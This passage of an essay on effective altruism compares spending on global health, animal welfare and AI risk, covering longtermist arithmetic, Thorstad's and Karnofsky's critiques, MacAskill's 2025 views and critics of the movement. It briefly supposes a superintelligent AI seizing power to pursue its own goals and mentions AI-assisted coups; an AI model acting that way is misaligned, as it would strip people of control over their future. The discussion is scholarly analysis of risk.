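|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $300 billion | $100 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.00033% | 1% |
| Share of the problem this solves | 0.000033% | 0.1% |

On these assumptions, the extra million does more good in global health only if solving all of global health would be worth over 3,000 times as much as ending factory farming.

The comparison depends largely on whether the two problems are equally tractable. Very little money goes into preventing ageing itself, partly because many scientists think it can't be done soon. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the movement's forum, argues that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight. Low spending is a good sign only if there is still something useful to spend more money on. The result also depends on how broadly one defines a problem. Malaria will look more promising than global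 health, although the same bed nets belong to both.

In 2016, 80,000 Hours rated AI risk over a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Such a comparison needs an exchange rate between extinction and illness. One scale published by 80,000 Hours treats reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours admits that these exchange rates are extremely uncertain, and it scores importance from a longtermist perspective. The framework therefore cannot show that the far future matters most, because its users have to decide that before they score importance.

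### Why the far future might matter most

The longtermist argument has three premises:

1. The wellbeing of future people counts as much as ours.
2. There may be vastly more of them than of us.
3. Some things we can do now would lastingly change whether they live, or how well.

If all three are true, the best things we can do are probably the ones that most improve the far future.

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) considered how many people the stars could support. Each year of delay before humanity settles space means the loss of an enormous number of possible lives, but because the stars will last for billions of years, this is a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would prevent. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concluded that a utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible,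 should follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis (2013) reached a similar conclusion from broader moral assumptions. He argued that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term path, which people might also improve in ways other than preventing extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with one in ten for AI that does not share human goals, one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 for all natural risks together. These figures are considered guesses. Ord also gave reasons that a non-utilitarian could accept, such as a duty to earlier generations not to throw away what they built.

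Greaves and MacAskill (2021) made the argument more precise in *The case for strong longtermism*. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, such as where to give money or which career to choose, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They count the far future as starting roughly a century from now. They judge options by what one can reasonably expect when deciding, not by how things turn out.

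The first premise rules out discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about 1/21,000 as much as a life today, and the argument would fail. Greaves and MacAskill report a near-consensus among moral philosophers against such discounting, but only 38 per cent of surveyed economists who specialise in the subject agreed.

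They use several benchmarks for the second premise. If ten billion people live in each century for a million years, which is within the usual lifespan of a mammal species, 100 trillion (10¹⁴) people are still to come. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, because they give some weight to space settlement and conscious digital minds. A small chance of a very large future can raise such an average far more than a high risk of extinction lowers it. A 50 per cent chance that nobody comes after us only halves the expected number, but a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the 100 trillion estimate by a hundred.

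The third premise is harder to defend, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that would last a very long time once the world entered them. Extinction is one, because humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Another is permanent control by a superintelligent AI, one that greatly exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. Such an AI might seize power to pursue its own goals, or a dictator might hand it power so that an ideology outlived him. Anyone who now changes the chance of entering such a state affects everything that happens for as long as it lasts.

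### One calculation

Greaves and MacAskill estimate what $100 achieves when a society spends it on AI safety and policy:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century is 0.1 per cent.
2. Carefully targeted spending of $1 billion would prevent 1 per cent of these catastrophes.
3. The $1 billion therefore cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000.
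4. Each $100 cuts it by one in a trillion.
5. With 10¹⁴ people still to come, that is worth 100 lives.

Bednets save a life for about $4,000 on the figures they use, or 0.025 lives per $100. AI work comes out 4,000 times better, even on their smallest estimate of the future. They repeat the exercise for pandemics and asteroids:

| Lives saved per $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
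| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the first column only AI beats bednets, and it has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often they hit the Earth. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide such estimates. Their figure of 0.1 per cent is cautious compared with the median estimate of 5 per cent in a survey of 352 AI researchers. The claim that $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred is their own judgement, and they cite no source for it. They do show how pessimistic a critic would have to be to favour bednets. If the risk were 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removed only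 0.001 per cent of it, $100 would save 0.001 lives, and bednets would save more. They consider these assumptions unreasonable, but admit that others may disagree.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Suppose a donor can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a million trillion. The gamble would save a million people in expectation, but it would almost certainly save no one. Most people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand. If they are right, expected value is not a reliable guide when probabilities are this small, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail.

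They have two replies. Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas imagined a long series of gambles that starts with a guaranteed benefit. Each later gamble has a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a far bigger prize. Anyone who prefers the first gamble to the last must at some point refuse a tiny drop in probability, however much larger the prize becomes. That also seems unreasonable, so every available rule has an unattractive consequence.

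The other reply is that the real probabilities are not so small. People wear helmets to reduce a risk of death of about one in a million, and by the calculation above, $1 billion of AI work has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. This argument works well for governments and very large funders. But a person who gives $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, and nobody makes everyday decisions based on odds that small. Such a donor could reason like a voter, who also contributes a tiny share to something important, though a voter sees the result of the election.

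Some effective altruists also doubt the large figures on the longtermist side. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes a donor who gives mostly to the Against Malaria Foundation. The donor accepted that malaria nets did not have the highest expected value, but thought the longtermist figures were "kind of like magic numbers".

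### Not knowing the long-run effects

Almost anything we do changes the distant future. A trip to the shops delays other people by a few seconds, which can alter who meets whom and which children are born. Nobody can foresee whether such effects will be good or bad, so for everyday choices they plausibly cancel out. Greaves and MacAskill argue that funding AI safety is different because it is meant to make AI safer and is more likely to do that than to make AI more dangerous.

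One reason for doubt is that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would have had no idea that science was worth supporting. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can only act on what they know, and can include "everything I haven't thought of" as one more possibility in their calculations. People can also fund research, or invest the money for a wiser generation to spend. Benjamin Franklin's bequest of £1,000 to Boston in 1790 had grown to almost $5 million two centuries later.

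These answers are convincing for asteroids, since a survey of the sky is very unlikely to bring one closer. They are less convincing for AI, where well-meant work might speed up the technology or start a race to build it. If help and harm were equally likely and equally large, the grant's expected benefit would be zero, even after multiplying by 10²⁴. If harm were slightly more likely, the same multiplication would make the expected harm enormous. The size of the future makes it more important to know whether the work helps or harms, but it isn't evidence for either.

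### People who may never exist

Most of the lives counted in the table are those of people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. On a person-affecting view of ethics, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. Someone who holds this view can accept all the numbers and still deny that it would be a tragedy if those people were never born.

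Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI could also make the future much worse without causing extinction. If a great many people, or conscious machines, will live under a superintelligent system in any case, we can make their lives better or worse, which matters under nearly every moral theory. The reply also works for pessimists who think the future will contain more suffering than happiness. But it doesn't resolve the disagreement about people who would never exist if AI killed everyone and had no experiences itself.

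A simpler defence of the argument is that extinction would also kill everyone alive. If only the world's 8 billion people count, Greaves and MacAskill's inputs imply 0.008 lives saved per $100, about a third of what bednets achieve. If the risk is 5 per cent, as the surveyed researchers estimated, rather than 0.1 per cent, the figure is 0.4 lives, or sixteen times what bednets achieve. So a donor who cares nothing for future generations might still choose AI safety, if the risk is as high as those researchers thought and money can reduce it as easily as Greaves and MacAskill assume.

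### Thorstad's correction to the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists have overestimated the value of reducing existential risk, even by their own moral standards. One of his targets is a later calculation by Bostrom, in which a cut in risk of one millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. The calculation assumes that humanity would otherwise survive for a billion years, but the risk over that whole period is different from the risk in this century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to lower the risk to about two in a million per century and keep it there for ten million centuries.

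Thorstad's most damaging point is that later dangers also reduce the number of future people we can expect. If every century carried the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for this one, humanity could expect to last about six centuries in all, provided it survived this one. At ten billion people per century, that makes 60 billion people, not 100 trillion. In Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, $100 of AI work would then save 0.06 lives, which is still about twice as many as the same money would save through bednets, but no longer 4,000 times as many.

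The same result holds for any constant level of risk. If the risk in each century is *r*, surviving this century is worth 1/*r* centuries of human life, and removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *r*. The gain is *r* × 1/*r*, which is one century of life. People who are very worried about existential risk therefore cannot also assume an enormous future unless they expect the danger to pass.

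Thorstad adds that longtermists often count how many people a planet or galaxy could hold, but the actual number depends on how many children people choose to have. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, so populations may stay far below that limit.

Longtermists such as Ord expect the danger to pass. They think humanity is in an unusually perilous period because its power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that a civilisation that survives this period could become very safe. It might spread to other planets, or use advanced AI to prevent further disasters. They may be right, and Thorstad's assumption of constant risk is a simplification. But to reach even 10¹⁴ people at ten billion per century, the average risk would have to fall to around one in 10,000 per century and stay there. Nobody has good evidence that it will. The very large figures in the table therefore also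 depend on risk staying very low far into the future, while the comparison for people now alive does not.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

Holden Karnofsky knew this argument years before he accepted it. In 2007, people from the rationalist community told him about Bostrom's paper and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In June 2010, GiveWell published his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

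Karnofsky set out his general objection in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, because three reviews are weak evidence. He thought donors should likewise adjust a rough estimate of a charity's value towards what they would expect of an ordinary charity, with a larger adjustment for a rougher estimate.

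Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. He assumed that good deeds have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If someone estimates a particular deed's value at *X*, and the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*, the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001. Karnofsky used this to argue that more extravagant threats deserve less attention in "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic.

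One of his examples was a 2010 argument by MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, in favour of a deworming charity. MacAskill had reasoned that even if the charity wasted a quarter of its money, it would still look excellent at about $4.60 per DALY. That figure came from the DCP2 spreadsheet, whose errors GiveWell uncovered in the same year as Karnofsky's post.

Karnofsky's formula is less secure than the general advice. It assumes that the value of good deeds follows a bell curve, in which extreme values almost never occur. Ord's list of health programmes looks different, with a few results far above the median. If extreme values are fairly common, a large claim deserves more weight than the formula gives it. Karnofsky himself trusted his intuitions more than the formula.

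In 2012 Karnofsky assessed the Singularity Institute in a long post on LessWrong. The Institute wanted to develop a theory for building a superintelligent AI whose goals were safe for humans. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent even if a hundred brilliant experts had checked the theory, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, a tool that gives advice rather than an agent that acts. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car, and a very powerful AI might work the same way. He concluded that the Institute's arguments would make a catastrophe more likely if people accepted them, and that withholding money was probably better for its mission than donating. He still called existential risk a fairly promising field for philanthropy.

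Four years later Karnofsky explained his change of mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had taken the lack of support from experts as a sign that they knew of strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he found that most of their colleagues had not thought about the matter. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but Stuart Russell, a leading researcher, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms compelling, and a conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist. He had also learned that reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward, might make it easier to build an agent than a tool.

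Karnofsky had once thought that supporters of the Institute relied on bets on tiny probabilities, but he found that its key staff mostly argued for probabilities of at least 1 or 10 per cent. He did not come to accept such bets himself. In May 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) announced that Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority that year. Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

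Karnofsky then applied the three factors in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The cause was important because he saw at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which could lead to a global catastrophe through misuse or accident. It was neglected because few AI researchers worked on the risks and few large donors funded that work. Tractability had been his main reservation, but he now saw technical problems that people could usefully study at once. The commitment at first involved senior staff's time more than money. He warned that work in this field could easily do harm, for example by provoking alarmist press coverage and then bad regulation.

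Karnofsky's reasons are better than an appeal to enormous numbers alone, but they rest mostly on who had thought about the problem, who had not, and who turned out to have no answer. Critics' failure to refute an argument is much weaker evidence than a trial of bednets. His social circle had also changed. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy, though he considered this a minor influence. But he had published his reasons for doubt in 2012 and publicly gave up the main ones when the experts' reaction to Bostrom's book went against them. His forecast has also held up well, since by 2025 AI had advanced much faster than most people had anticipated.

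### The case in 2025 and 2026

Supporters now rely less on arguments about the distant future. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) calls longtermism "not all that cruxy", meaning that the decision to work on AI does not depend on it. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do almost any mental task as well as an expert and at lower cost. If it arrives within a decade or so, it will transform the lives of people already alive, and an ordinary concern for one's children and grandchildren is enough to make it a priority. This premise is much easier to accept than one about 10²⁴ future people, but the argument then depends heavily on forecasts of how soon such AI will arrive.

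MacAskill was writing for a movement unsure of its purpose. Some members who worked on AI safety regarded effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that had served its turn, and others wanted it to go back to global health and animals. He proposed a "third way", in which the movement would keep its existing causes and also take on the wider problem of making the transition to a society with AGI go well. His list of new cause areas includes:

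- what character and values AI systems should have, and whether the systems themselves can be harmed
- AI's power to persuade people and distort public debate
- the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power
- who should govern space

He suggested that at least 30 per cent of the movement's teaching material should cover causes outside the established ones, and that about 15 per cent of its people should work mainly on these other causes, with that share rising to 30 per cent or more.

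MacAskill's reasoning still follows the three factors. AI safety has become much less neglected. By his account, a technical researcher could start on around $1 million a year, including shares in the company, while hardly anyone was training to work on AI-assisted coups. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he complained that companies were racing to build AGI without any idea of what a good society with trillions of AI beings would look like, and admitted that he had "no clue" either. He is trying to find out through his own work, which he calls "AGI Preparedness". More recently he has proposed making deals with AI systems that may not share human goals, and aiming for "viatopia", a condition from which society could reach a very good future without having to settle now what that future is.

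The new causes are weakest on tractability. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* concedes that they have few organisations and jobs, so for some time most people who care about them will have to work on something else. MacAskill also sees a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass humans within ten years. If it doesn't, he expects progress to slow once investment can no longer grow so fast, and AI could then take a long time to surpass humans. He plans to keep his present focus for the next five years and then reconsider it.

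## The critics who reject the method

Supporters of bednets and supporters of AI safety disagree about where money should go, but both estimate how much good each option would do and recommend the one with the highest figure. A number of philosophers, economists and political theorists reject this method, for reasons that are not always compatible. They object that it leaves unjust institutions alone, that it favours whatever is easy to count, that its estimates omit harm done by aid, and that it gives rich donors power over poor people who cannot hold them to account.

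### Unjust institutions

In her review *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2015) notes that MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* uses the word "oppression" only once. MacAskill explains how to relieve poverty but not why it persists. Srinivasan traces its persistence to trade and finance, debt, war, corruption and the exploitation of labour, among other things, and thinks effective altruists are interested in power only so they can work alongside it. The review made an impression within the movement, and the person who opened a *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* on its forum considered it some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time.

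Srinivasan argues that effective altruists' method favours conventional politics in practice, though she grants that they could in theory support an anti-capitalist revolution if it would do the most good. MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. About one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become Members of Parliament, and he put the expected value of her trying at £8 million. Nobody could do the same calculation for a revolutionary, because they would have to assign a value and a probability to a society that nobody can yet describe. When the figures are mostly guesses, effective altruists rely on common sense like everyone else, so their method helps least with the most political problems.

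In a 2015 Boston Review forum on Singer's ideas, the economist Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize that year, called development a political problem rather than a financial or technical one. He tells students who want to help Africans to go to Washington or London and oppose the arms trade, harmful tariffs and trade deals that benefit only drug companies. Daron Acemoglu, also an economist, argued in the forum that if long-run growth depends on political institutions, a watchdog such as Amnesty International may do more for poor people than a health charity, though nobody can measure its effect.

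Singer replied that effective altruists will work for large-scale reform if it has a higher expected value than bednets. He argued that evidence that another strategy works better therefore can't refute effective altruism, "because effective altruists will then adopt that strategy". He added that people often do not know the root causes of poverty or cannot change them, and that saving lives and preserving sight are "not bad for Band-Aids". The philosopher Brian Berkey later turned this reply into a dilemma for the critics. If they think reform would do more good, they agree with effective altruists about the aim. If they think people should pursue reform even when it does less good, they need to explain why, and Berkey finds no plausible explanation. Srinivasan had also complained that effective altruists think only about individuals. Jeff McMahan answered that he is neither a community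 nor a state and can decide only what he himself will do.

The programmer Ben Kuhn called Singer's move "the slippery utilitarian" in a post titled *The Slippery Utilitarian*. Singer's reply means that no finding could refute the principle, but it doesn't show that the movement's organisations have looked hard at political options. The economist Eva Vivalt, in *In defense of effective altruism*, accepts much of the criticism but thinks it applies to the movement's choices rather than to its idea. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein (2016), in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, rejects that distinction. She argues that people who judge everything by its consequences should judge their own movement by its regular effects, intended or not.

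The charge that effective altruism ignores institutions is only partly true. Open Philanthropy has paid for criminal justice reform in the United States and for policy research on development, and the cage-free campaigners have also pushed for new laws. But these are all reforms within the existing order. In his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a 2023 collection of critical essays, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks why effective altruists don't consider anything more radical. Longtermists fund work that slightly raises a tiny chance of an enormously better future, he argues, and revolutionaries recommend the same thing. Both a revolution and the far future could turn out terribly.

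Pettigrew's comparison is hard to answer. Effective altruists fund AI safety, so they plainly do not insist on measurable results, though many critics blame their neglect of radical politics on a bias towards such results. Most effective altruists probably neglect it because they think radical change would fail or make things worse. That opinion is reasonable, and twentieth-century history offers plenty of support for it, but they did not get it from a cost-effectiveness model.

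Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York, has moved the argument from poverty to the donors' own wealth. In *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering*, Crary (2026) told the Oxford Union that effective altruists treat giving like an investment, so rich people can look for the highest return without asking whether they came by their money justly. In another talk that spring, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) argued that longtermists help AI companies avoid similar moral questions. If building AGI is humanity's most important project, exploited workers, biased algorithms and heavy energy use look like minor problems.

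Where a fortune came from affects how much praise the giver deserves, but it doesn't settle what to do with the money now. If rich people owe part of their wealth to the poor, they have an even stronger reason to hand it over, though the poor should then probably decide how to spend it, because the money would be repayment of a debt. Her point about AI is stronger, because almost any present harm looks small beside 10²⁴ future lives. But by the same arithmetic, a company does far greater wrong if its work raises the risk of extinction, so the argument is a poor excuse for building AGI quickly.

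### What is easy to count

Crary (2021), in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, applies the charge of measurement bias to Animal Charity Evaluators, which evaluates animal charities roughly as GiveWell evaluates health charities. In 2019 it gave nine organisations one of its two highest ratings, and at least eight of them worked on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, while the other two aimed to replace it. The evaluator explained that it was more confident in its estimates of short-term welfare gains than in those of long-term efforts to change the system. Crary thinks this method undervalues sanctuaries, activists who oppose new factory farms in poor countries, and vegan groups that work through churches and markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods.

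She accepts that the favoured reforms can reduce many animals' pain and might even hasten the end of factory farming. They might also help it survive by making it more acceptable. Nobody has good evidence either way, so it is defensible to prefer the measurable gain, but that preference reflects an attitude to risk and does not show that the other groups achieve less.

If that were the whole objection, better measurement would meet it. Crary thinks the trouble goes deeper, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

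1. Effective altruists try to judge actions from no particular standpoint, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe".
2. But values such as justice and dignity are part of social life, and only people with the right experience and sensitivity can recognise them.
3. People who stand back from all particular perspectives therefore lose sight of some of what matters.
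4. Benevolence is also only one part of morality. Sometimes the right thing is to give people what they are owed, even though another act would make others happier, and the result is then not morally worse.
5. So there is no single quantity called "the most good" by which to rank every action.

Crary takes this argument from a group of women who studied philosophy at Oxford around the Second World War, especially Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. If it is correct, changing the metrics won't help, because effective altruists have given up the abilities they would need to judge a political movement at all.

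In a simpler example from Srinivasan, a person could spend the evening with a grieving friend or earn money for an effective charity. A strict utilitarian would recommend earning the money, while a moderate one would allow the visit if the person had done enough good elsewhere. Srinivasan thinks both misunderstand the reason to go, which is that the friend is in distress. An essay in The New Atlantis adds that someone who comes across a problem usually knows more about it than a distant donor does, and that the pull the person feels towards helping is part of this knowledge. Effective altruists tend to treat that pull as a bias to correct.

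*The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), edited by Carol Adams, Crary and Lori Gruen, collects such worries from scholars and animal advocates. One contributor defends spending $600,000 to diagnose cancer in Esther, a companion pig. By GiveWell's estimates, the same money would save about 140 people. Adams discusses Singer's decision to pay for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease, which he told an interviewer in 1999 was probably not the best use of his money. Adams thinks he should simply have said that he cared about his mother and was responsible for her.

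Pettigrew, who gives to GiveWell's charities but has written against longtermism, is more sympathetic to Singer. He estimates that five years of nursing care in Britain cost about £200,000, enough, by effective altruists' estimates, to prevent the deaths of fifty children. It may have been right to pay, but he finds it understandable that the figures made Singer hesitate. In his experience, effective altruists care no less than others about the people near them, and are more distressed than most about people they will never meet. He describes this as a view from everywhere rather than from nowhere.

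Donors also don't have to be impartial to prefer bednets. Suppose someone counts a neighbour's wellbeing as 50 times as important as a stranger's. A gift that does 100 times as much good abroad is still twice as good by that person's standards. Pettigrew makes this point without the numbers, and it answers most of the complaints about coldness. It also challenges an ethic of caring for one's own circle, because rich people mostly know other rich people and so would mostly help them.

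This reply does not answer Crary's own argument, since she denies that anyone can add up the good. But she accepts that it is often right to promote other people's wellbeing, and a donor who has decided to do so must still choose where to give. If one clinic prevents blindness in ten people and another in the same town prevents it in a thousand for the same money, "more good" has a clear enough meaning. The meaning is much less clear when the choice is between bednets, hen welfare and AI safety. Her objection is therefore serious for cause prioritisation, which requires weighing very different goods against each other, but weak for comparing two malaria charities.

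Iason Gabriel, a political theorist, takes a position between the two sides. In the Boston Review forum he called the duty to do the most good plausible, but objected that effective altruists look only at the total gain. Suppose a charity could help 100 people who live near a road or, for the same money, 60 poorer people in remote villages, many of them illiterate or disabled. A donor who counts only the total will always choose the people near the road, and those in greatest need will keep going without help. Effective altruists can accept most of this objection. MacAskill's definition is impartial but still allows extra weight for people who are badly off. But it excludes rights and justice as ends in themselves, and Karnofsky has said that GiveWell was not interested in those.

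The contributors to the 2023 book also appeal to local knowledge. Brenda Sanders and Simone de Lima describe campaigns in neighbourhoods in the United States and small towns in Brazil that promote meat substitutes to people who cannot afford them and live far from any shop that sells them. Any resident could have told the campaigners about these obstacles. Pettigrew thinks effective altruists should learn from this, but rejects the stronger suggestion that local knowledge makes evidence of results less necessary, because cause and effect in a society are hard to see even for the people living in it.

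Some effective altruists doubt their own expertise. Taillandier and colleagues interviewed one who asked how far "a smart but non-expert person" could reach valid conclusions by reading, and another who complained that trials were expensive, often showed barely any effect, and had left people tired of "that level of rigour".

### The harms of aid

In the Boston Review forum, Deaton argued that randomised trials capture only the immediate effects of a programme and miss its context and unintended consequences. If saving a life really cost a few thousand dollars, he wrote, the large aid agencies would have solved the problem already, since they have far more money than effective altruists and use the same evidence. He argued that the real obstacle is bad government, and that aid can make it worse by freeing rulers from the need to please their citizens. He gave the example of Rwanda, accusing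 President Paul Kagame of "farming" children by keeping more of them alive in return for foreign support of an oppressive regime. Acemoglu feared that when outsiders take over services such as health care, people lose trust in the state and stop trying to hold it to account.

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, had made a related case against Singer for years. In *Poverty is No Pond*, Wenar (2010) argued that giving to a charity is unlike wading into a pond. According to the blog post *Risky Giving*, the essay faults Singer for being too optimistic about how much donors can know and for failing to stress that each donation carries some risk of harming very poor people. In "The Deaths of Effective Altruism", published in *Wired* in March 2024, Wenar accused GiveWell of advertising the lives it saves without saying enough about people its charities might hurt. He proposed that before making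 a decision that could harm strangers, donors should look someone they love in the eye and ask whether they would still go ahead if that person could be among those hurt.

The essay drew many replies. The economist John Quiggin (2024), in *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people*, observed that Wenar's reasoning applied just as much to government aid and older charities, so it was not really about effective altruism. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected that the test has donors imagine a loved one harmed by their action, but not a loved one who dies of malaria because they did nothing. Chappell (2024), in *A trilogy on anti-philanthropic misdirection*, accused Wenar of "moral misdirection", meaning that he left readers with less accurate beliefs about what matters most. Someone who wrote only about the side effects of vaccines would do the same, even if every sentence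 were true.

The best-known worry about bednets is that people fish with them and so empty lakes of young fish. MacAskill examined this claim in *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism*, a reply to Larry Temkin, a philosopher who had relied heavily on Deaton. MacAskill found that the newspaper article behind the claim rested on a single study of households along Lake Tanganyika, which did not connect the nets to falling fish stocks. Surveys by the Against Malaria Foundation's partners, who were checking their own work, found that over 80 per cent of nets were hanging in homes after six months, and so were not being used for fishing.

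The trials offer better reassurance because they counted deaths from every cause, including any the nets caused, and child mortality still fell. To cancel the benefit that GiveWell forecasts for Congo, the harm would also have to be very large, at about one death for every 690 nets the grant adds. MacAskill concedes other drawbacks, such as mosquitoes that become resistant to the insecticide, local traders who cannot compete with free nets, and health workers who leave other tasks. He wrote in 2019, but nothing in the newer survey from Congo suggests harm near the level needed to cancel the benefit.

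The effect of aid on governments is much harder to determine. Simeon Djankov and colleagues, in "The Curse of Aid" (2008), studied 108 countries and found that large amounts of aid made them less democratic. Sam Jones and Finn Tarp found a small positive effect on political institutions in 2016. On growth, MacAskill quotes a review whose authors think aid generally helps, and the economist Owen Barder, who doubts that any effect would be "bright enough to shine through the statistical fog". All of this concerns official aid as a whole, much of which goes to governments. A study in The Lancet (2010) is closer to Acemoglu's worry. Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated that governments cut their own health spending by at least 43 cents for each dollar of health aid they received. They found no such cut when the money went to non-governmental bodies, and a later reanalysis questioned the finding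 about governments.

MacAskill draws three distinctions that weaken Deaton's case against bednets. Deaton writes mainly about aid between governments, while most individual donors give to charities. His evidence concerns attempts to promote growth, but health programmes have a far better record, including the eradication of smallpox, which has saved more than 60 million lives since 1980. And donors need to know how good the best programmes are, not the average ones. Deaton himself wrote in *The Great Escape* (2013), the book Temkin relied on, that health campaigns had saved millions of lives.

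The last distinction depends on being able to tell which programmes are best. Vivalt collected results for cash transfers, deworming, small loans and other programmes. An excerpt in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) reports that these results varied widely from place to place and, where they clustered, were close to zero. That supports Deaton's warning about applying a result from one country to another. It is also one reason to prefer nets, which researchers have tested in many trials, to programmes tested in only one or two.

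Temkin also suggested that gifts might each do good but together do harm. MacAskill knew of no evidence for this and saw no reason why harms should multiply when benefits only add up. Acemoglu's argument supplies a possible reason, since a single grant won't change how citizens see their government but a decade of grants might. GiveWell's fear of discouraging other funders in Congo is similar. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, mentions AIDS programmes that drew so many doctors away from other work that deaths from other causes rose. He still concludes that people should give generously and think carefully about where their money goes.

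On the available evidence, nets do far more good than harm, and Wenar has not shown otherwise. Chappell's reply does less to answer Wenar's demand for openness. Doctors tell patients about side effects even when the treatment is clearly worth having, because the patients bear the risk. Pettigrew, in a response summarized on Longterm Wiki, accepts that charity evaluators should disclose harms more fully and include them in their calculations. GiveWell already discusses many of these harms in its longer documents, but its headline figures include only lives saved.

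### Power over the people helped

Rubenstein accepts much of effective altruism, including that some gifts do vastly more good than others and that donors should care about the difference. A devoted librarian's million-dollar gift to a library may be a worse use of the money than surgery that prevents hundreds of people from going blind, and she thinks donors should have an answer for the people who miss the surgery. She objects to what members learn about themselves. Singer and MacAskill both compare a donor to someone who runs into a burning building, and MacAskill also describes giving as an amazing deal. Rubenstein calls this a "hidden curriculum" that teaches members that they are heroes, that doing good is an individual project, that they need not listen to the people they help, and that anger is out of place. She admits she has no evidence of how far members absorb these lessons.

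Rubenstein is right about who takes part in the movement. Its main purpose was for a long time to help very poor people, yet very few of them belong to it. A donor who considers only wellbeing sees a child's death from malaria as bad luck, while someone whose rulers have stolen the health budget sees it as an injustice. Rubenstein thinks a movement that included such people would recognize more of these injustices.

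Deaton asked why nobody consults the poor about what they want, and cited polls in which Africans gave priority to other things. Singer was puzzled by this, replying that nobody has to sleep under a net and that the charity GiveDirectly gives poor families money to spend as they like. But being free to refuse a net doesn't give people a say in whether the money should go to nets, schools or roads. The GiveDirectly example also has limits, because GiveWell took the charity off its list of top charities in 2022 and advised donors to fund programmes it had found much more cost-effective, rather than leave the choice to the recipients.

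In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight, with GiveWell's support, surveyed roughly 2,000 people in poor parts of Kenya and Ghana about how they weighed saving lives against raising incomes. Respondents valued saving lives, particularly young children's, more highly than GiveWell's staff had. This is good evidence that bednets do not go against recipients' wishes. But when GiveWell revised its scale the following year, it gave the survey a weight of 30 per cent, half the 60 per cent it gave its donors' opinions. Its staff's opinions made up the other 10 per cent.

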